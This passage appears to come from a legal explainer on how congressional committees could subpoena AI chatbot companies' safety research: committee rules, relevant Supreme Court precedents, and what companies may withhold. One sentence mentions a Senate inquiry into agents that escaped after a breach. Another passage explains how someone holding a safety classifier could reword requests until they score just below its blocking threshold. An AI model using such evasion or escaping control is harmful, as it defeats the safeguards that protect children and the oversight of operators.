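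Durbin had a reasonable complaint too. He said Republicans wanted to keep talking rather than consider their own amendments, and a chair who always waits for the minority to finish might never get a vote. But by forcing the vote, Durbin gave Crow an argument for ignoring the subpoena. A chatbot company's lawyers would look for the same kind of defect in a committee's vote.

### How other committees differ

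Several other committees could investigate AI companies. The table gives their subpoena rules for 2025 and 2026. Each committee can also vote to issue a subpoena.

| Committee | What the chair needs | What the minority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary | The ranking member's agreement or a committee vote | Refuse to agree, prolong debate, or stay away from the vote |
| Senate Commerce | No objection from the ranking member within 72 hours, or else a committee vote | Object and force a vote |
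| Senate Health (HELP) | A committee vote to authorize the investigation, and another if the chair is to issue subpoenas alone | Vote against; ask for a closed meeting about the investigation |
| Senate Homeland Security | 72 hours' notice to the ranking member | Comment, but not block |
| Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (part of Senate Homeland Security) | 48 hours' notice to the leaders of the full committee | Comment, but not block |
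| House Energy and Commerce | Notice to the ranking member, with 72 hours' consultation if practicable | Comment, but not block |
| House Oversight | Nothing further | Nothing before the subpoena goes out |
| House Judiciary | Consultation with the ranking member at least a day ahead, except in an emergency | Comment on the draft, but not block |

The waiting periods for the three Senate panels exclude weekends. At Senate Homeland Security and its investigations subcommittee, the chair can skip the wait by certifying in writing that the subpoena is urgent.

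The Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, tried to get the power to issue subpoenas alone. *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a guide by the law firm Covington, says the committee had not adopted new rules by late June 2025, probably because of this dispute. Cruz evidently failed, because the rule that the Congressional Research Service reproduces still lets the ranking member object. The guide adds that, under the rules then in force, the minority could object and then block a subpoena vote by staying away, because the committee needed at least one minority member present to hold one.

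Cassidy had no more power than Hawley to issue a subpoena alone, although his letters of September 2025 looked more threatening because he chairs the whole HELP Committee. Unless a majority of his committee had authorized an investigation, the committee still had to hold at least one vote before a subpoena could be issued.

Hawley may have a stronger position in his newer inquiry, into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. His disaster management subcommittee belongs to Senate Homeland Security, which lets subcommittees adopt subpoena rules that differ from the full committee's, although a subcommittee chair must normally give the committee's leaders two days' notice. If Hawley's subcommittee has adopted a rule like that of the investigations subcommittee, he can subpoena OpenAI about escaped agents without any Democratic votes.

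Jordan could subpoena AI companies about foreign regulation while senators were still writing letters about children, partly because the House rules only required him to consult the senior Democrat on his committee and show him a draft. No House chair is known to have subpoenaed chatbot safety research, though Comer at Oversight and Brett Guthrie at Energy and Commerce could each have done so alone. They may have had other priorities. Axios' *Key House tech panels take shape* (January 2025) predicted that deregulation would be a theme across the House committees that handle technology.

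A committee could also have subpoenaed safety research without announcing it. Neither chamber requires public notice of subpoenas, and the Congressional Research Service notes that comprehensive figures are hard to find for that reason. The House Homeland Security Committee can forbid a recipient to reveal a subpoena if the chair and ranking member agree or the committee decides to. However, politicians who want credit for confronting technology companies have little reason to keep a subpoena secret.

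### What members without a gavel can do

Bloomberg Law's *New Congress Expected to Zoom to Private Sector Investigations* (2025) notes that ranking members cannot compel anyone to respond. Gathering many signatures does not give them that power. The two letters that Casar led in August 2026 had 51 signatures in total, according to Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but the signers could only call for hearings.

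The chairs of several House committees could have subpoenaed the companies' chief executives on their own authority, but these chairs were all Republicans, as was the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. The headline of another article by Stanciuc, which named Johnson as the only person who could put the executives under oath, was therefore too narrow.

Minority members have some formal tools. In the House, a committee must act on its members' requests to subpoena additional witnesses, so Democrats could put Republicans on record as refusing to call an AI executive. A federal law also lets seven members of House Oversight, or five members of Senate Homeland Security, require information from executive agencies, but not from private companies.

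In the Senate, the minority's main power is to block subpoenas. A ranking member who withholds agreement can force the chair to hold a vote, and can sometimes prevent the vote. Unusually, the HELP Committee's rules also let any committee member request the information an investigation obtains, so a majority that subpoenaed a company's research could not keep it from the minority.

A minority letter also shows what its signers might do with a majority. In February, Covington's *Democratic Investigations Agenda Is Coming Into Focus* (2026) warned companies that some Democratic letters could lead to subpoenas the following year. In May, Covington's *Today's Press Release Could Be Tomorrow's Subpoena* (2026) gave the example of Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who had written to many financial and technology companies. She would gain subpoena power as chair,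 although the committee's rules would require a Republican's agreement or a vote. Casar wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic less than three months before the election, which may have given both companies a reason to answer at least in part.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates, puts their majorities at at least 250 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate. They remain in the minority until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Until then they can send document and preservation requests, but they probably can't issue subpoenas until committees organize and adopt rules early in the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026).

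In the House, Robert Garcia of California is in line to chair Oversight, Jamie Raskin of Maryland to chair Judiciary, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey to chair Energy and Commerce. If their committees keep the current rules, each will be able to subpoena an AI company without Republican consent.

The Senate chairmanships are less settled. Durbin is retiring, and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island plans to succeed him as the senior Democrat on Judiciary, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. Seniority usually counts most in choosing Senate chairs, which would favor Maria Cantwell of Washington at Commerce and Bernie Sanders of Vermont at HELP. The most important choice for AI companies may be at the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, where Blumenthal has been the ranking Democrat. If he becomes its chair, he could turn his September questions to OpenAI into a subpoena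 after 48 hours' notice.

Some of these Democrats have promised aggressive investigations, but they have said little about chatbot safety research. On election night, Garcia said, "Lawyer up." K&L Gates reported that his interest in "corporate corruption" includes companies' misuse of personal data. That could bring in chatbot makers. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Pallone has threatened to seek a nationwide halt to data center construction unless AI gets guardrails. The tracker in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) shows that party leaders promised in late November to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia. Morrison Foerster expects hearings with AI leaders and scrutiny of energy costs and chip exports.

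Hawley's chatbot inquiry has no obvious successor. He will lose his chairmanships along with the Republican majority, and Whitehouse's plans for Judiciary center on the Justice Department. Other senators who have written to AI companies will gain influence. Schatz, who helped lead two of the 2025 letters, will be majority whip, the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, according to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026). A whip organizes votes and has no subpoena power, but Schatz could press a committee chair to take up the subject.

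Committees in both chambers must adopt and publish their rules again in each Congress, but they usually keep most of the old text. K&L Gates thinks it unlikely that House Oversight would limit its own powers. Senate Democrats could try to make subpoenas easier to issue, but Cruz's failure suggests that this is difficult even for a chairman whose party has the majority. If the Judiciary Committee keeps its current rules, Whitehouse will need the Republican ranking member's agreement or a vote with two Republicans present, either of which he might get for a subpoena about harm to children.

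### What happens to unfinished demands

A House committee's subpoena expires when that Congress ends, though the next House can issue it again. All House members face election every two years, so each House is legally a new body. In a 2008 case about subpoenas to White House officials, the federal appeals court in Washington noted that the subpoenas would expire with that Congress.

Jordan's subpoenas to AI companies should therefore lapse on 3 January. Raskin could renew them, but he is unlikely to continue a Republican investigation of foreign speech rules. The documents the companies have already produced should stay with the committee, so its new Democratic majority could read them.

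The Senate is different because only about a third of its members face election at a time. In 1927 the Supreme Court called the Senate a "continuing body" and held that a dispute over one of its investigations was not moot just because a Congress had ended. If Grassley and Durbin agreed on a subpoena to a chatbot company in December 2026, it would probably remain in force in January, and the new chair would decide whether to pursue it.

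What happens to a document request depends on whether anyone still wants the answers. Yemi reports in *Trump DOJ’s worst nightmare is about to take the Senate gavel* that Whitehouse revived several old requests to the Justice Department before the attorney general's confirmation hearing in July. A new chair could also revive Hawley's letters, and fix the drafting before resending them.

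## What gives Congress the power to demand a private company's research?

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations or subpoenas, but the Supreme Court has inferred the power to investigate from the power to make laws, because lawmakers need facts to legislate well. Congress can therefore compel a company to hand over its research only to help with a task that the Constitution gives to Congress, usually legislation.

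These limits apply to subpoenas, not to letters like Hawley's, so a court would consider them only if a committee subpoenaed the same records and a company refused to provide them.

### The banker who ignored the Senate

The leading case came out of the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, in which oilmen bribed the secretary of the interior for leases on federal land. A Senate committee wanted to know why the attorney general, Harry Daugherty, had not prosecuted the people involved. The committee subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, first for testimony and bank records and then for testimony alone. He ignored both subpoenas, so the Senate had him arrested. A federal district court freed him, reasoning that the Senate was really putting the attorney general on trial.

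The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). It relied partly on history, noting that the British Parliament and the colonial legislatures had compelled testimony and that the House had claimed the same power in 1792, with the votes of James Madison and four others who had helped write the Constitution. It also reasoned that legislatures often lack information that other people have, that "mere requests" for it often fail, and that what people volunteer may be inaccurate or incomplete.

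That argument fits the chatbot letters well, since a company could ignore Hawley's questions or answer them selectively. The ruling covered only testimony, because the Senate was no longer pursuing the bank's records, but the Court later applied the same reasoning to documents.

### Private affairs

A company might argue that its research is its own business. The U.S. Supreme Court came close to accepting this kind of argument in *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1880). A House committee was investigating a private real estate partnership in Washington because a bankrupt firm that owed the government money had an interest in it. Hallet Kilbourn refused to cooperate, and the House jailed him. The Court held that the inquiry was judicial rather than legislative, and noted that a bankruptcy court was already dealing with the matter. It also wrote, much more broadly, that Congress had no general power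 to investigate citizens' private affairs.

Later decisions rejected most of that broad language. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the Court has since called it "loose" and "severely discredited". In *Hutcheson v. United States* (1962), the Court read *Kilbourn* as protecting, at most, the private affairs of people who hold no public office when the inquiry could not lead to any valid law. A company's safety tests of a product it offers to the public do not fit that description well, because Congress often regulates products.

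Character.AI and OpenAI would also have a weak argument if they objected that families' lawsuits have already put the matter before the courts. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court held that Congress can compel information for legislative purposes even if the information might also be useful in a pending lawsuit.

### The three tests

A congressional subpoena must pass three tests:

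1. **Legislative purpose.** The inquiry must concern a subject on which Congress could legislate. This includes how existing laws are working, proposed laws, and social or economic problems that Congress might want to fix.
2. **Jurisdiction.** The House or Senate must have given the committee authority over the subject.
3. **Pertinence.** Each question or document must relate to the subject under inquiry.

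A recipient also keeps its constitutional rights and certain privileges, so passing these tests does not entitle a committee to every record.

John Watkins, a union organizer, won his case on the third test. In 1954 he testified before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities. He described his own cooperation with the Communist Party but refused to say whether certain former associates had been members, because he believed they had since left the movement. A trial court convicted him of contempt of Congress, fined him $100 and gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence.

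In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Watkins's conviction for refusing to answer a subcommittee's questions. Refusing was a crime only if the question was "pertinent", and the subcommittee had not made clear what it was investigating, so Watkins had no fair way to tell whether he was entitled to refuse. If a witness objects that a question is not pertinent, a committee must now state the subject of its investigation and explain how the question relates to it, unless the subject is already unmistakable.

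The Court also wrote in the opinion that Congress is not "a law enforcement or trial agency" and has no power to expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. These passages would be the most useful to a chatbot company.

### Why judges don't examine motives

Two years later, the Court showed how hard it is to win a case by relying on those passages. Lloyd Barenblatt, a psychology instructor at Vassar College, refused to tell the same House committee whether he had belonged to the Communist Party. A court sentenced him to six months in prison and fined him $250 (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*, 2013). Barenblatt argued that the committee's charter was too vague, that nobody had properly explained why the questions were pertinent, and that the committee really wanted to expose people.

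In *Barenblatt v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Barenblatt's conviction and wrote that Congress can investigate any national interest on which it might legislate or "decide upon due investigation not to legislate". The Court also refused to consider the congressional committee's motives, as long as the committee was acting within its constitutional power.

The Supreme Court went further in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a case about documents. In 1970 the Senate Judiciary Committee's internal security subcommittee was investigating whether the Fund, a nonprofit, could harm military morale through its activities. It subpoenaed a New York bank for "any and all records" of the group's account. The group sued, claiming that the subpoena was meant to stifle its speech, and lost. The decision is best known for protecting members of Congress from such lawsuits,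 but the Court also wrote that a valid inquiry needs "no predictable end result", since investigations, like other research, sometimes lead nowhere.

This deference makes sense because a senator may want both a new law and publicity, and a judge can't reliably tell which mattered more. Congress also can't be expected to know what law it wants before it has the facts. In *McGrain*, the justices presumed that the Senate was investigating to help it legislate, because that was its only legitimate reason to investigate.

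The rule has a serious drawback, because a committee that mainly wants to humiliate someone can usually connect its questions to some possible law. Barenblatt went to prison under this rule. It also makes a senator's hostility a poor defense for a chatbot company. After the Judiciary Committee approved his chatbot bill in April 2026, Hawley wrote that no amount of profit justified "the DESTRUCTION of our children". A company could quote that as proof of bad intent, but eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* also quotes his next sentence, which called for a vote on the bill.

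### Presidential papers are different

In April 2019 three House committees issued four subpoenas to two banks and an accounting firm for the financial records of President Trump, his family and his businesses. Much of the material went back about a decade. Trump sued to stop the firms from complying. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020), seven justices decided that the lower courts had been too deferential to the House and told them to reconsider. Chief Justice John Roberts listed four considerations for subpoenas that seek a president's personal information:

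- Does the legislative purpose justify involving the president, or could Congress get what it needs elsewhere?
- Is the subpoena any broader than reasonably necessary?
- How detailed and substantial is the evidence of a legislative purpose?
- How much of a burden would the subpoena place on the president?

A chatbot company would want a court to apply these considerations because item 14, the catch-all in Hawley's September annex, is much broader than necessary. But Roberts based them on the rivalry between Congress and the president, and he criticized the lower courts for relying on cases that did not involve a president's papers. He also wrote that Congress may not use a president as a "case study" for general legislation because of the president's unique constitutional position. Congress can presumably use Meta as a case study, since Meta has no such position.

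The Congressional Research Service reads the decision the same way and says the considerations appear "tailored to presidential records". Applying them more widely would be hard to reconcile with *McGrain*. A company can still raise them when negotiating with committee staff, who may agree that a narrower subpoena is better for everyone.

Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent would help companies far more. He argued that Congress has no power to subpoena private, nonofficial documents for legislative purposes, whether or not they belong to a president. According to Thomas, no Congress of the founding era issued such a subpoena, and as late as 1827 the House refused to let its Committee on Manufactures subpoena documents. Under his rule, Congress could not use a legislative subpoena to obtain Meta's risk assessments. But no other justice joined the opinion, and adopting it would mean abandoning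 the *McGrain* test for private documents.

### Could Congress pass a law about chatbots?

The first test is easy to pass here because Congress is already considering several such laws. The main one, Hawley's GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create new crimes for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit minors to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0. As of 29 June 2026, the bill had nineteen cosponsors but had not yet received a vote in the full Senate, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026).

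Other senators have proposed different approaches. In June 2026, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set federal rules for chatbots on child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported in July that a bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children.

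On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, but the House had passed its own version and the two chambers would have to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The bill was one of four proposals the committee advanced that day to protect children from addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

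Any of these bills not enacted by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. That would not matter much for a later subpoena, because the test is whether Congress *could* legislate, and senators can reintroduce the bills.

A second legislative purpose is to review existing law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts how online services collect personal information from children under 13. Congress may want to know whether the law still works when a child can enter a false birthday and then confide in a chatbot for months. Item 13 of the annex, about users who change their birth dates, is directly relevant to that question.

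A company could raise two objections. One is that the GUARD Act was an afterthought. Hawley mentioned no bill in his August letter, and he introduced the Act only on 28 October 2025, eleven days after the deadline in his September letters (Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025)). But the district court in *McGrain* said much the same about the Senate's legislative purpose, and the Supreme Court disagreed. The justices would have preferred an express statement of purpose at the start but did not require one. Hawley came close to providing one in September 2025, when he wrote that a hearing had clarified what evidence Congress needed to act. A subpoena issued now would also come after the committee's vote on the bill.

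The other objection is that the GUARD Act would violate the First Amendment, so the inquiry could not lead to a valid law. ITIF argues that the bill tramples free speech, and civil liberties groups have called its language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Even if they are right about this bill, Congress could instead require companies to report incidents or test their products before release. Internal research could also help Congress write a narrower law by showing which features harm children.

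### Is this really law enforcement?

Hawley's August letter gives Meta a better argument. He asked whether the company's products enabled "criminal harms to children" and whether it misled the public or regulators, and a prosecutor might open an investigation with the same two questions. The public statements, risk reports and decision records he requested would together show what Meta claimed, what it knew at the time and who was responsible, which is much of what the Federal Trade Commission would need for a deception case.

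The September letters are accusatory too, particularly in the items about dependency and suppressed research. A company could reasonably say that Hawley had already reached a conclusion and was looking for evidence to support it.

Meta could also argue that *McGrain* is different. The Senate was investigating the Department of Justice, which Congress funds and regulates, and the justices based their presumption of a proper purpose on that subject. The Congressional Research Service describes the presumption as applying to investigations of "governmental activity". Courts might examine more closely a subpoena that accuses a private company of crimes.

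Even so, the precedents favor Congress. The Senate resolution in *McGrain* named the attorney general and accused him of specific failures, but the Court held that an investigation was not invalid just because it might reveal a crime. In *Watkins*, the Court condemned investigations conducted "solely" to punish people or promote the investigators. In *Tenney v. Brandhove* (1951), it suggested that a committee exceeds its power only if it has obviously taken over a job exclusive to the courts or the executive branch. The Court also refused to examine lawmakers' motives in *Barenblatt* and *Eastland*, which both concerned private parties.

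Hawley's questions also have legislative uses. If Meta misled regulators, Congress might give those regulators the power to inspect internal safety records. If junior staff approved the rules on romantic conversations, Congress might require a senior executive to sign off on such rules. Employees' names would be less useful, since job titles would show how the company made the decision.

Hawley's wording could still expose a subpoena to legal challenge. The Senate resolution in *McGrain* said that the testimony would support "legislative and other action", and the Court criticized the reference to other action but found it too vague to invalidate the inquiry. It suggested that a definite statement of an unlawful aim would be different. If a committee announced that it was subpoenaing Meta to prove the company guilty, it would give Meta's lawyers strong evidence of an unlawful aim. A committee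 should say which laws it is considering and leave the phrase "criminal harms" out of its statement of purpose, unless it is explaining the proposed new crimes.

### Does a crime subcommittee cover engagement design?

A committee that goes beyond its assigned subjects can lose in court. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a House committee with authority to investigate "lobbying activities" pursued an official of an organization that sold political books. A court convicted him of contempt, but the Supreme Court held that lobbying meant approaching Congress directly, so the committee had no power to investigate efforts to influence the public through books. The justices chose this narrow reading partly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment.

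A chatbot company could make a similar argument about Hawley's inquiry. Senate Rule XXV, which divides subjects among the committees, gives the Judiciary Committee civil and criminal court proceedings, among other things, and gives the Commerce Committee the regulation of consumer products and services. Subscription plans and features that keep teenagers chatting sound like consumer protection problems. Commerce also handled the August bills on addictive design.

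But the GUARD Act went through the Judiciary Committee, and courts look at a committee's past practice when the wording of its jurisdiction is unclear. ITIF describes the companions the bill would restrict as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support. Those are engagement features, and items 4 to 6 of the annex concern how companies build and justify them. Lawmakers who want to punish companies for how a product interacts with children have good reason to ask how it works.

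The crime subcommittee's narrower remit probably would not matter, because under the Judiciary Committee's rules the subpoena would come from the full committee. Courts are also reluctant to enforce limits on a committee's jurisdiction. Under *Tenney*, they ask only whether an inquiry "may fairly be deemed within" the committee's province. Hawley's requests about sexual content, self-harm and companionship should easily meet that test. Requests for subscription counts are less certain to meet it on their own, but a court would probably treat them as background to the main subject rather than as a separate investigation.

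Congress could avoid the dispute by having another committee issue the subpoena. Senate Commerce has the clearest claim to jurisdiction over engagement design, and House Oversight can investigate "any matter". Whichever committee issues the subpoena must also follow its own rules. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court overturned a contempt conviction because a committee had broken its rules by not properly considering a witness's request for a private hearing.

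### Which items are pertinent?

Hawley's requests are weakest on pertinence, although this is easy to fix. Most of the September annex clearly relates to children's safety. Safety tests, harmful replies to minors and the number of minors using the product would all help Congress decide whether and how to act.

Some items need an explanation:

- **Users on each plan (item 9).** This covers adults as well as children. A committee could say that it wants to know how many people a new law would affect, or whether payment records could help to verify ages.
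- **Total hours of use (item 11).** This also covers adults, but it provides a comparison. Three hours a day would be more worrying if children spent much longer on the product than adults did.
- **Medical advice (August letter).** False medical advice to adults has little to do with harms to children. It could still be relevant to whether Meta misled the public about its safeguards.
- **All related documents (item 14).** This would sweep in sales records that have nothing to do with children's safety, and a company would have a good argument for withholding them.

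A company should object in writing to each item it considers irrelevant and ask for an explanation. Under *Watkins*, the committee would then have to explain how the item relates to its inquiry, unless its relevance was already clear. A company that stayed silent would be in a weaker position because it would have given the committee no chance to explain.

The committee could prevent most of these arguments by attaching a short statement to the subpoena, such as:

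> The committee is examining how AI chatbots affect users under 18, whether existing law protects them, and whether Congress should pass legislation such as the GUARD Act. Subscription figures will help the committee estimate how many users a new law would affect and determine whether companies could verify ages through payment records. The committee does not seek invoices or sales records that contain no information about minors.

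## What can a company lawfully withhold?

A chatbot company can withhold anything that a senator requests by letter, but it may be committing a crime if it lies to the committee or corruptly hides records from an investigation. After a subpoena, it needs a legal reason for each record it withholds. Committees accept that they must respect constitutional rights, but they claim the power to overrule most other objections, including some that would succeed in court.

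### Attorney-client privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret if they were made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine similarly protects documents that lawyers and their helpers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Both are common-law privileges, meaning judges developed them and the Constitution does not mention them.

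Congress maintains that common-law privileges do not bind it. The Constitution gives each chamber the power to investigate and to make its own rules, and in Congress's view judges cannot limit that power with rules they made for courts. A committee, usually through its chair, therefore decides whether to accept a claim. The Congressional Research Service lists four things a committee may consider:

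- how relevant the records are to the investigation
- whether the committee could get the information elsewhere
- whether the claim might fail in court
- how cooperative the witness has been

Committees are likely to give substantial weight to a valid claim of attorney-client privilege. In 1955 the Senate reported that its committees had, with few exceptions, respected the confidentiality of conversations between lawyers and clients.

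Companies that want to withhold privileged material can cite the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Mazars*, the case about President Trump's financial records. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that recipients of congressional subpoenas "have long been understood to retain common law and constitutional privileges", and gave attorney-client communications as an example. But the Court did not decide the case on privilege, so his statement does not bind other courts. The Congressional Research Service doubts that it changed anything. In the historical example that Roberts cited, the committee's chairman had said that Congress alone could decide whether to accept a privilege claim.

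A federal judge in New York took a similar view in *Bragg v. Jordan* (2023). According to Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations* (2025), the judge read the sentence to mean that a witness may claim a privilege and the committee may overrule it.

Courts rarely rule on privilege claims against congressional subpoenas. Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* (2025) says there is "virtually no pre-enforcement review" of these subpoenas, so a company would usually have to refuse and risk contempt to get a ruling. John Eastman, a lawyer who had advised President Trump, could sue in 2022 because the House committee investigating the Capitol attack had subpoenaed his emails from his former employer, Chapman University. The committee asked the judge to decide his privilege claims, although it reserved the right to overrule such claims itself in future. It won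 on the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from communications that further a client's crime or fraud.

Congress probably has the stronger legal position, but a committee chair has good reasons to accept a sound privilege claim. A fight over a lawyer's memo could take months, and the facts it contains may be available from another record.

### Risk assessments that lawyers commission

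Suppose a family sues Character.AI, and the company's lawyers hire a testing firm to simulate 2,000 conversations between Character.AI chatbots and suicidal teenagers. The firm produces a table of results and a report on the causes of the chatbots' failures. The lawyers then write a memo on how the findings might affect the lawsuit.

The memo is privileged, and a committee would rarely have a good reason to demand it. The report is a harder case, because a court would ask why the company wanted it. In a 2014 case about an internal investigation at the defense contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, a federal appeals court held that the privilege covers an investigation led by a company's lawyers if getting legal advice was one of its significant purposes. Epstein Becker Green's *Ethics Workshop Handout* (2015) reproduces the decision.

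Other judges have been less willing to protect company documents. McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database* describes a 2017 decision that denied protection to Walmart's investigation of alleged corruption in Mexico, where an in-house investigator had reviewed business records and interviewed witnesses to find out what happened. Cohen & Gresser's *How Sausage Is Made* (2021) discusses a case in which a judge refused work-product protection for memos that a company had needed to satisfy its auditor.

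If Character.AI would have run the same tests before its next release anyway, hiring a testing firm through its lawyers might not protect the firm's report. The company would have a much better claim to protection if it ordered the tests only to prepare for trial.

The table of results has the weakest protection. A client cannot make a fact secret by telling it to a lawyer. In court, the company might withhold the table as work product, unless the other side showed a substantial need for it. But it should expect to tell a committee how often its chatbots failed. In Item 1 of his September annex, Hawley asked companies for the "dates, scope, and results" of their assessments, which they can give without revealing any legal advice.

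A lawyer's approval also doesn't turn an ordinary business record into legal advice. Meta's legal staff helped approve the leaked rules on what its chatbots could say, but the rules were instructions for running a product. A lawyer's note on a draft, warning that a passage might break state law, would be legal advice, and Meta could black it out and hand over the rest of the draft.

### When lawyers interfere with research

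A company may lose attorney-client privilege if it uses lawyers to conceal what its researchers found. In a letter that Senator Blackburn's office published, senators wrote that researchers had accused Meta's legal department of altering and blocking work on teenagers' safety and using the privilege to hide it.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of Washington, D.C., applied the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* and gave Meta a week to produce four internal documents about research on teenagers who used its social media platforms. In the documents, researchers described lawyers' advice to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work, including advice to take out findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use them. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had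 used legal advice for misconduct, but did not decide whether it had. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta's reply that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

The D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn the ruling in July 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), it held that the decision was not a clear and indisputable error, which does not mean the court agreed with Williams. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California had already reached the opposite result in January on certain Meta documents about young users. These were probably the same documents as in the D.C. case, because the title of the California order, cited in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026), refers to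 "Four Meta Documents".

A committee chair seeking papers like these could cite Williams's ruling as evidence that the privilege claim might fail in court, and Meta could cite the California ruling to defend the claim.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

Companies have no general right to withhold trade secrets from Congress. They sometimes cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authority. The Congressional Research Service found no sign in the Act's history that Congress meant it to cover lawmakers or their staff. Courts have also held that a law against public disclosure does not justify withholding records from Congress, because giving a record to a committee is not public disclosure.

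In August 2025 Hawley asked Meta for its "guardrail/classifier specs". A classifier is a program that scores text, for example on how likely it is to be sexual, and a guardrail uses such scores to block or change a reply. If a chatbot refuses every message that scores above 0.8, someone with a copy of the classifier could keep rewording a request until it scored 0.79. Publishing the specifications could therefore make the chatbot less safe for children and help competitors. These are good reasons to limit who sees them, but they would not excuse Meta from complying with a subpoena. Senators could probably learn most of what they need from a list of the subjects the filter covers, its error rates and its known gaps.

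Hawley offered no confidentiality in the August letter. In September he added that a company with proprietary material "may confer with Subcommittee staff on an appropriate confidentiality agreement". Such an agreement might limit who can read the records, where staff keep them, and when the committee may quote them.

The company could do little if a senator broke the agreement. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber, and the Supreme Court has extended this protection to committee work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest in its record. The Court held that the Clause protected him, but not his arrangement with a private publisher. Meta would almost certainly lose if it sued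 a senator for reading its classifier specifications aloud at a hearing.

A confidentiality agreement with Hawley's staff might not bind other senators, and a Democratic chair will take over the subcommittee's files in January. Morrison Foerster advises companies to assume that anything they give Congress will become public. An agreement is still worth having, because committee staff who break their promises will get less cooperation from the next company. The company should at least ask for notice before publication, so it has time to argue for redactions.

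### Constitutional rights

**First Amendment.** Courts weigh a witness's freedom of speech against Congress's need for the information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never struck down a congressional subpoena on free-speech grounds. A chatbot company could argue that its content rules are editorial decisions and that staff will stop debating them frankly if Congress can read the drafts.

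CBS won a similar argument in 1971, in the House rather than in court. A subcommittee had subpoenaed unused footage from a documentary, *The Selling of the Pentagon*, to check for deceptive editing, and the network's president, Frank Stanton, refused to provide it. The full committee voted 25 to 13 to recommend holding him in contempt. The House then sent the matter back to the committee after several members warned of a chilling effect on the press.

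Meta could expect less sympathy from a court for withholding rules that allowed romantic conversations with children. A closer precedent is the case of Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified advertising site Backpage. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed him while investigating sex trafficking, and a federal court rejected his First Amendment defense in 2016.

The **Fourth Amendment** forbids unreasonably broad subpoenas, but it may not protect a company from item 14, the catch-all in the September annex. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld a congressional subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organization on specified subjects. It reasoned that a broad inquiry justifies a broad subpoena, and that a committee cannot be expected to know which files exist. A company would do better to show the committee how much work the search involves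 than to argue that item 14 is too broad. It might explain, for instance, that the item covers four million emails, and offer to start with the twenty employees who made most of the decisions.

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them, but corporations have no such privilege. An employee generally cannot use it to withhold the company's records, even if they would incriminate the employee personally. An employee may be able to withhold a private diary if the committee does not know it exists, because handing it over would confirm its existence.

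### Nondisclosure agreements and court orders

A private contract does not excuse a company from obeying a subpoena. If OpenAI had promised an outside firm to keep a red-team report secret, it might cite that promise to decline a request made by letter. It might even welcome what lawyers call a "friendly subpoena", which would give it a defense if the firm complained.

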